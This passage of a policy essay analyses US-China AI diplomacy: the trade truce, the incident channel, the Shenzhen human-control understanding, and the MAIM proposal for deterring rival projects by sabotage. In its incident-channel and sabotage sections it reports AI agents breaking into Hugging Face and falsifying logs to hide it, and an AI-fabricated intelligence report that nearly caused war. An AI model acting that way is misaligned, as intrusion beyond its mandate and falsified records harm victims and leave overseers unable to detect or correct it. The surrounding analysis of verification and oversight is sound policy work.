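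Both governments appear to be using the truce to escape their dependence on each other. Einar Tangen, a Beijing analyst quoted by Outlook India, called the extension "a temporary sandbag holding back a structural flood". Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump was in Manila with the leaders of India, Australia and Japan, promoting deals to reduce their reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals. China is funding chip factories for the same reason. A government would have less need to spend so much on alternative supplies if it expected the standoff to last.

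The truce supports step 3, since the two governments settled on limits without a treaty, and step 5, since each has reason to fear that the other would respond by causing a shortage of magnets or chips. But fear of a full-scale war plays little visible part in the truce, which might work in much the same way between two countries without nuclear weapons.

### A truce that both sides are trying to outgrow

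Suppose that a government would gain g by breaking the truce, and that its rival's export controls would then cost it h. If new suppliers or better factories reduce that cost by a share r each year, the government has reason to keep the truce for t years, as long as:

**h × (1 − r)^t > g**

If h is 10 and g is 4, the truce is worth keeping for about four years when r is 20 percent and for nearly nine when r is 10 percent. Nobody knows the real values. The two countries are unlikely to stop depending on each other's supplies at the same time, and the years in between are dangerous. If the United States found other sources of magnets in four years while China still needed foreign chips, Washington could tighten its chip controls without fearing much in return. The commitment problem therefore arises again, because Beijing can foresee this and has a reason to use its control over rare earths,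 or to demand major concessions for not using it, while American factories still depend on its supply.

Every cut in supply persuades customers to pay for alternatives, which raises r and shortens the time the threat of further cuts remains useful. This restrains both governments from acting early. MiningMX reports that China has tightened rare-earth sales to Japanese companies after remarks by Japan's prime minister about Taiwan, and shipments of magnets to Japan fell by 19 percent in September. Japanese companies now have more reason to buy elsewhere, even if that is expensive. American chip controls have given Chinese companies a similar reason to buy from Huawei.

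An AI agreement would probably depend on the same chips. Inspectors might count them to check compliance, and Washington could threaten to cut off supplies if China cheated. Both methods work best while China needs chips that the United States and its allies control. If Chinese factories could make enough good enough chips within four years, a ten-year agreement would need some other penalty for its last six years. China would also need to open its own chip production to inspection, and Washington should ask for that while China still needs the supplies it could cut off.

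Beijing may not want an agreement on those terms anyway. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said in September that the United States led China in AI "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that he meant to keep that lead. A limit agreed now could look to Chinese leaders like a promise to stay behind. Washington could make an agreement more attractive by selling China more chips, which would also take customers from Huawei and keep China dependent on American chips for longer. But a larger stock of chips would help China catch up and make any later cut-off less damaging.

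## What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

The two governments have promised each other much less about AI than about chips and rare earths. Since 2024 they have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans. By early December 2026 they had announced no limit on how powerful an AI system either country may build. Step 4 of the argument, the claim that an informal limit can cover AI, therefore rests so far on the narrow promise about nuclear weapons and on a vaguer promise, not published by China, about military operations.

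### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The White House said afterwards that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

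Biden and Xi Jinping went further in Lima that November, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). This is the kind of all-or-nothing limit that Schelling thought stable. Both sides also gave up little by agreeing to it. The United States had adopted the same policy in 2022, and few leaders would want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without them. In the formula for repeated dealings, this means the payoff from cheating (T) is no larger than the payoff from restraint (R), so such a limit can last even if nobody can detect a breach.

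A breach would be hard to detect. A missile launched by a computer looks the same on radar as one launched on a president's orders, so each government would probably have to learn of a breach from spies or defectors. The temptation to cheat could also grow. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter, to make sure it could retaliate if an American strike killed its leaders. A Chinese government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might want a similar system.

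The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces can still use AI to watch for incoming missiles, sort intelligence and suggest responses. War on the Rocks notes research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. A president who personally ordered a launch because of a false warning from an AI system would not be breaking the agreement.

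### Talks led by trade officials

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they chartered the boards for trade and investment, but formal talks on AI did not begin until September. A few days before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed regular talks in which each government could tell the other about AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

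After the Washington summit, each government published its own account. The United States announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China said that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse", and that "AI must be kept under human control".

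Both governments can promise to prevent the misuse of AI because neither has to define "misuse". In Geneva, the Americans had accused China of misusing AI, so the promise is vague in the way Lipson warned about.

Bessent and He also run the negotiations over tariffs and rare earths, so the AI talks get senior attention and the two men can trade concessions across subjects. But this also means that any dispute over chips could disrupt the AI talks. In August 2022, China suspended several military dialogues, including one on safety at sea, to protest an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and the two presidents did not agree to resume them until November 2023. Beijing could suspend the AI talks just as easily if the trade truce collapsed.

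### How an incident channel might work

Bessent described the new channel in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said either government should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious AI incident. He also expected the two sides to compare "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

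Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

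Triolo also noted that a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. California passed such a law in 2025, but it gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, and they report to the state rather than the federal government.

Even the company may not know what has happened. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, but the company did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If those agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing until at least a week later.

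A warning also has to be believable. Suppose that an American AI agent disables a Chinese power station, and Beijing thinks it 60 percent likely that Washington ordered the attack. Washington would deny this whether or not it was true, so a bare denial leaves Beijing's estimate at 60 percent. Now suppose that Washington would hand over detailed records of what the agent did with probability 0.8 if the incident was an accident, but only 0.2 if it was an attack, because convincing forgeries are hard to make. If the records arrive, Beijing's estimate falls to

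**(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27 percent**

If no warning arrives, the estimate rises to about 86 percent. Silence would therefore look suspicious on a channel that both governments normally used, and that suspicion might be the main penalty for not sending a warning.

The numbers would be less favourable in practice. VOA reported that the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so even honest officials might pass on false records. Accurate records would show Chinese engineers what American systems can do. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in weapons inspections. Triolo thought the channel could survive a period of tension, depending on how well the two governments protect such information.

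A proposal from researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, addresses some of these gaps. They want the two countries to agree on shared terms for AI risks and graded responses to them. For example, a minor break-in might lead to a message between technical staff, while an incident involving nuclear command might lead to a call between presidents. Graded responses would suit ambiguous evidence much better than the permanent punishment in the formula for repeated dealings. But the two governments would have to agree on the boundaries between grades, and Schelling found such differences of degree hard to settle without explicit negotiation. The proposal is notable because of CICIR's ties to the state, though those ties don't make it Chinese policy.

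### An unwritten promise in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* in The Epoch Times (Frudd, 2026).

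VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that neither government put this in writing after the meeting. In the Chinese account, published by Global Times, Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death"), on the Czech website Centrum.cz, observed that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described, or only to a general principle that Bessent described more specifically.

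Bessent's wording leaves at least two possible meanings for the promise. The wide one covers every military decision that AI makes, which could include a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile. The narrow one covers only major operations, which neither government has defined. Centrum.cz also asked what counts as human involvement, such as whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. An officer who approved 500 targets in a ten-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each, and would probably accept whatever the computer recommended.

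Unlike the Lima statement, this promise would restrict something that both armed forces want. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. A force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, so T is well above R. An outside observer would also struggle to tell whether a human had approved a drone strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

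### After Shenzhen

The two governments had chosen 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue opens"), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Whether the round took place is unconfirmed. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry called American rules on chips and rented computing power an attempt to "suppress China's artificial intelligence development", according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The ministry also objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets.

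Military officers have been meeting more regularly. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that a working group on unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The two governments had agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, but they were still working on it in November, slowed by disagreements among officials in the Trump administration.

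### Confidence-building and arms control

Arms control restricts which weapons states may build or own and what they may do with them, for example by setting a ceiling of 1,200 missile launchers. Confidence-building measures, such as a telephone line between two presidents, are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other's actions, so that they are less likely to start a war by mistake. War on the Rocks classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures because they would not restrain AI development or change the balance of AI power, and came with no means of verification or enforcement.

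The table applies the same tests to each step.

| Step | What it limits | Who could detect a breach | Likely cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Nothing | Nobody, as there was no promise to break | None |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | Perhaps spies or defectors | Distrust, but no agreed penalty |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | No known limit on AI | Nobody, as there was no known promise to break | None |
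| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Nothing; the two sides agreed to meet | Both governments, at once | Bad publicity |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing; each side is to give warnings | The other side, if it traces an incident | Suspicion that the incident was deliberate |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Nothing; he described what he expected | Nobody, as there was no new promise | None |
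| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November 2026 | Perhaps AI acting alone in major military operations | Almost nobody, as key terms are undefined | Distrust, but no agreed penalty |

Confidence-building measures can still be useful in a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. In October 2016 President Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about hackers interfering in the American election. But governments can easily abandon such measures. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness.

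### Why neither government will slow down

After the September summit, Trump said he was not "putting on brakes" because the United States led China by 12 to 18 months, CBS News reported. He also did not want to share American technology, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". After Shenzhen, he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. But he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and he still believed "whoever wins SI wins".

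Beijing is pushing ahead too. In its latest five-year plan, it tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Chinese officials already regard American chip controls as an effort to hold China back, so they would probably see an American proposal to slow down the same way. They presented the talks with Washington as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

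Both countries would take a risk by slowing AI development. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead at today's pace of progress. If both countries slowed to half that pace, China would need 24 months to reach the current American level, and the United States would still be just as far ahead by then. An equal slowdown would therefore preserve the American lead, and China would have to give up its hope of closing the gap. If only the United States slowed to half pace, China would catch up in 24 months, or in 36 if the lead were 18 months.

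Washington should therefore find an equal slowdown fairly attractive if it could be sure China was complying, but it cannot be. Trump's refusal to open American AI to China makes inspections even less likely, because Beijing would expect to inspect American laboratories in return. China would also have reason to refuse an agreement even if both sides would keep it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the National Security Council, blamed the closeness of the race. On a panel that VOA reported, he said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China has much more to lose from a pause if it is one year behind than if it were ten years behind, when it would have little hope of winning and might welcome one. McGuire thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the two countries could agree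 on.

Bessent also argued that safety was a reason to go faster. He called Chinese models "dangerous" because hackers use them in cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Chinese officials could make the same case about American models after the break-in at Hugging Face. If each government thinks stronger AI is its best protection against the other's, even shared fear of AI can push both to speed up.

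### Fear of war and fear of accidents

Biden and Xi may plausibly have made the Lima statement because they feared nuclear war. The statement is about nuclear weapons and predates the incidents of 2026. That fear would not show that they expected to lose a full-scale war, as step 1 requires, because even a leader confident of winning would not want a machine to start one.

Fear of accidents explains the incident channel better than fear of war does. A full-scale war would have been just as destructive in 2025, so the danger of war alone cannot explain why the two governments set up the channel in September 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The channel is also meant for mishaps like that one, and Triolo named unauthorised access by an AI agent as a likely trigger. The two presidents were also about to meet and wanted something to announce, which is a more ordinary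 explanation for the timing.

The two fears overlap when an accident could start a war. According to War on the Rocks, an intelligence report fabricated by an AI system almost led the United States and China into war in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. If that is roughly accurate, officials had a strong reason to want a quick way to check such reports. Accidents are more frightening when a war would be so destructive, so step 1 contributes indirectly to the result. But the incidents seem to explain better why the two governments acted when they did and why they chose an incident channel over a limit on AI.

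### First steps or substitutes

Supporters of small steps point to the Cold War. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow eventually led to nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to computer security incidents. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Regular meetings would let American and Chinese officials get to know each other and develop a shared vocabulary, which they would need to negotiate a limit. Each government would also learn how the other normally behaves, so a sudden change could serve as an early warning.

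The opposite worry is that talks will replace limits. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. The talks let both presidents claim progress on safety while their companies keep building more powerful systems, and they may weaken pressure for stricter limits. Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as a major achievement of Trump's trip and stressed that it had nothing to do with competition. An agreement that leaves competition alone is easy to reach because it restrains so little.

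The record since 2024 fits the second view slightly better. The two governments have widened the subject from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, but the wording has become looser, and the newest promise is known only from an American official's account. But only two years have passed, and the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years after setting up their hotline to agree on their first limits on strategic arms.

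The Cold War precedent is also weaker than it looks. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests within weeks of each other, so the missile crisis probably led to both steps. The later limits on missiles depended on satellites that could count silos, which the hotline could not provide. The equivalent for AI would be a joint effort to work out how inspectors could count chips or check a data centre without learning its secrets. Bessent has talked about comparing safety tests instead, which could make each country's systems safer, but neither government would learn from this what the other was building.

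## The threat to sabotage rival AI projects

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI, but either could try to limit the other's by threatening to attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence based on that threat. The paper called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War name for mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If fear of sabotage held states back, step 5 would work even without a treaty.

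The proposal assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might escape nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could not trust a promise to hold back. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI, so they would have reason to stop the project whether they expected it to succeed or fail.

Hendrycks and his colleagues most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors. A small lead could then grow very quickly. If a rival is six months behind when automation makes the leader's research ten times as fast, then by the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace.

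A worried state would start with espionage and covert sabotage. If these failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. Each step would give the target a chance to back down.

Several measures are meant to keep this standoff stable. Governments would discuss which projects they could not tolerate and how their responses would escalate. They would avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals panicked, and would eventually let each other inspect the centres. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, suggests that supporters of the idea should also want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

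### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that states are already close to this kind of standoff and that they should strengthen it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated how likely the forecast is to come true. He put a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give the forecast about a 25 percent chance.

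Delaney's numbers also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and Washington does not back down. Washington might then keep building, but a full-scale war could also begin this way. The estimates are personal judgements, and small changes to them matter. If each were 80 percent, the forecast would have a 51 percent chance of coming true.

There is little sign that the two governments think this way yet. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr observed that American officials assume they can stay ahead. He added that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. But Beijing has some reason for alarm. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues also note that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission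 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI.

### What the threat needs in order to deter

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on a threat to retaliate, MAIM relies on a threat to strike first. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the two systems differ and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, because the project is damaged either way.

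MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Most of them come down to four requirements:

1. The threatening state can see a dangerous project in time to act.
2. Both sides can recognise the line that would trigger an attack.
3. The attack would work, and would set the project back far enough to matter.
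4. The target believes that the attacker would accept the retaliation.

### Seeing the project in time

AI projects are currently easy to find. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories also have weak security, so a capable intelligence service could probably steal their plans.

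It is harder to tell what the computers inside are doing. Rendall and colleagues observe that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that developers might hide data centres or spread the work over many smaller ones. Even developers struggle to predict what their next system will be able to do. In July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign government would usually know less than the developer.

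How long rivals would have to act depends on how fast a recursion would go. Abecassis worries that it could be too fast for them to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Suppose a rival needed three months to discover the project and two to decide what to do. It would have a month left to act if the step took six months, but a six-week step would be over before the rival even discovered the project. Nobody has observed a recursion, so a government would have to plan without knowing which case it faced.

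### A line both sides can recognise

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. This sounds different in kind from ordinary research, and Schelling thought that such differences made the best limits. But a company could approach the line gradually, letting AI write more of the code this year and plan more of the experiments next year, without ever giving a rival an obvious reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing", and MIRI makes the same objection. The line is also very close to the danger, so a rival that waited for a clear breach might have little time left to respond.

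Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney likewise notes that Russia does not know exactly which aircraft or drones NATO would shoot down, but would probably send more if it knew that NATO would not shoot any down.

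These examples show that a vague threat can discourage an extreme act. They are less helpful for AI, because companies can advance it by steadily improving their products, without a sudden, unmistakable move like an attack on a power grid. A vague threat might make both governments nervous about AI research while leaving them unsure when to stop.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But both countries would have to give up some useful AI, and a state would have to threaten an attack long before anyone could show that a project was dangerous.

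### Whether sabotage would stop a project

One precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges enriching uranium in Iran. Abecassis says it probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack permanently disabled 11 percent of a project's chips, and the work slowed in proportion, a year-long project would take about six weeks longer. A six-month delay would require disabling a third of the chips. The developer could also replace equipment, move the work or return to a saved copy of its system.

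In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence that Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. He had not seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he acknowledged that his sample was limited.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They argue that powerful states could block the best hardware's fragile supply chains for months or years, and that protecting everything would slow a developer down. This is plausible while a few companies make most of the essential equipment. But a delay helps only if the attacker can use the time. Six months might be enough for a rival close behind to catch up, while a country with no comparable project would have to attack repeatedly.

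The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter a state even if sabotage usually works. Suppose a project costs 5, would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and has a 90 percent chance of being stopped by sabotage. It is still worth 10 on average, more than it costs, so the state goes ahead. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, made the similar point that a state that gives up its project is certain to lose it, while one that continues loses it only if the attack succeeds.

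Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, from punishment, which adds a separate harm. In the example, denial would have to work more than 95 percent of the time, or the attacker would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to pay for protection and would reveal its hostile intentions by refusing to negotiate. Leaders who dislike large gambles might also stop earlier. But leaders who think their country's survival depends on superintelligence would probably keep going unless a rival threatened more than sabotage.

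### The threat and the war it risks

A threat to sabotage a nuclear power's AI projects also invites a threat in return. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy as evidence that vague threats deter. But if the policy deters attacks on the power grid, it might also deter the larger cyberattacks that MAIM would require.

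Physical strikes would be far more dangerous. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If China fired even a single conventional missile at the American mainland, it could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

The comparison with Iran does not remove this difficulty, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Data centres have already become targets, as when Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was at war with the United States by then, and it did not have to strike American soil.

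A simple calculation shows how the danger of war limits the threat. Let x be the chance that a rival's project, if left alone, leads to domination, and let D be the loss from that. An attack stops the project with probability s but starts a full-scale war with probability w, at a cost of W. Attacking is worthwhile if:

**s × x × D > w × W**

Suppose a government considers domination and full-scale war equally bad, and puts x at 0.4. The table uses invented numbers to compare two kinds of attack.

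| Attack | Chance of stopping the project (s) | Chance of war (w) | Fall in the risk of domination (s × x) | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Missile strikes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | No |

The target would have reason to believe a threat of cyberattack, but a cyberattack probably wouldn't stop the project. Missile strikes might stop it, but the target would have reason to doubt that they would come. MAIM conflicts with step 1 here, because the more certain both governments are that a full-scale war would be disastrous, the less either will believe the other's threat to bomb its data centres.

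Fear could make the threat believable. If the government came to think domination 80 percent likely, missile strikes would reduce that risk by 48 percentage points, more than the 40 percent risk of war. The government would then be willing to start a war. Deterrence would work if the other side backed down. But if the other side thought the threat was a bluff, or believed its survival depended on finishing the project, the threat would lead to the war it was meant to avoid.

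Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that without agreed steps, a frightened state might go straight to war. That is a good argument for discussing limits and warnings in advance, but a weaker one for threatening attacks, because a leader who has publicly promised to strike will find it harder to wait when the evidence is unclear. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studied the other with near paranoia. Small sabotage might therefore be a believable threat, but relying on strikes against data centres would be reckless.

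### When a preventive attack becomes tempting

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to attack before a rival's AI changes the balance of power. It considers AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and sets out the variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, they conclude that the race does make war more likely, "if people believe in powerful AI".

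The preventive-attack formula from Japan's decision in 1941 compares a state's chance of winning now with its chance later. It helps explain why leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter so much. If they think the AI will bring modest economic gains, the two chances are nearly the same and they can wait. If they expect it to bring lasting military supremacy within a year, they will see their later chance as close to zero. They could believe this even if the AI was much less powerful than they feared.

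This makes it hard to advise governments. Leaders could let a dangerous project continue if they don't understand what AI might do, or attack unnecessarily if they expect too much of it. Hendrycks and Khoja want officials to become more alert to the danger and more willing to accept sabotage in self-defence, but that change would also make a wider preventive war easier to justify.

Mazarr thinks the temptation to attack a rival's AI projects will stay weak because superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through thousands of small advances. A discovery must still pass tests, and factories must make the resulting weapon. If he is right, there will be no single moment when a rival must attack or lose everything. But a slow decline can also lead to war, as it did when Japan's leaders expected their naval strength to decline over three years. Nuclear weapons are a better reason to expect caution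 than slow AI progress.

As an alternative to MAIM, Mazarr recommends that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, hide and protect its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to discourage conflict by making American AI infrastructure more resilient. This lowers s in the formula, so an attack achieves less. But hidden projects are harder for a rival to monitor and would be harder to inspect under an AI agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a secret, heavily protected race would cause panic.

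### Convincing a rival that a lead is safe

A leading state could also reduce the danger by convincing its rival that it would not abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines when this is possible, focusing on the fear that the United States might use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival.

In the model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first sends a costly signal of restraint. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. War reduces each side's payoff by c, while exploitation reduces the rival's by V<sub>B</sub>, which is larger than c. Exploitation gives an aggressive leader V<sub>D</sub> and a restrained leader nothing.

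The leader can't signal restraint by spending money that will be gone whatever it does later. An aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, because it hopes to dominate afterwards, so it will spend at least as much. Patell and Guest find that the same is true of future spending that the leader commits itself to.

A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise can work if it is at least as large as V<sub>D</sub>, because even an aggressive leader then does better to hold back. The rival no longer needs to know what kind of leader it faces. But a large enough penalty is hard to find. Public anger or a damaged reputation might mean little to a government that other countries could no longer resist.

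Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could back a promise by placing something valuable under another party's control. For example, it might put many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if Washington broke the promise. But a country made rich by AI could perhaps afford to lose the chips, or take them back by force. Another option would be to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries, but engineers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and foreign governments cannot yet check them.

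Leaders can also change. If p is the chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive once it has the advantage, the rival will wait only if:

**p ≤ c / V<sub>B</sub>**

If domination would be five times as bad for the rival as war, it will tolerate up to a 20 percent risk of domination. If domination would be only twice as bad, it will tolerate up to 50 percent. Step 1 therefore helps with reassurance, because the more destructive a war would be, the more doubt the rival will tolerate about the leader's future behaviour.

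A real rival would also be unsure whether AI can bring a decisive advantage and whether the leader will get one. Suppose Beijing puts each of these chances at 50 percent, and the chance that Washington would exploit the advantage at 50 percent too. The overall risk is 12.5 percent, below the 20 percent limit. If AI progress raises all three estimates to 70 percent, the risk is 34 percent and Beijing has reason to attack. If Washington could then persuade Beijing that the chance of exploitation was only 40 percent, the risk would fall to just under 20 percent.

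Reassurance can therefore work when a rival is unsure about American power and intentions. It probably cannot work when the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. For the first case, Patell and Guest suggest smaller steps, such as regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Washington has already said that it does not seek to dominate China, but that statement is easy to make and a later president could reverse it. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins also makes it less convincing.

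In the model, the rival can only fight a preventive war or do nothing. A rival would lose much less by launching a cyberattack than by going to war, so it might choose sabotage at a far lower level of suspicion. Demonstrating restraint could therefore prevent a war without preventing the attacks described in MAIM.

### Sabotage as the penalty for a broken agreement

The idea of using force to back an AI agreement is older than MAIM. In 2023, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to advanced AI development whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Hendrycks and Khoja present sabotage as a way to reach enforceable agreements gradually. They argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect violations and stop them.

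An agreement would solve some of MAIM's problems. The two governments could agree on a written red line that neither would find by itself, and inspectors could look for breaches before spies found them. A government caught breaking its promise would also find it harder to present a limited response as unprovoked aggression. Delaney thinks verification would be crucial to keeping such a standoff stable for years, because a state that cannot check its rival has reason to break out first.

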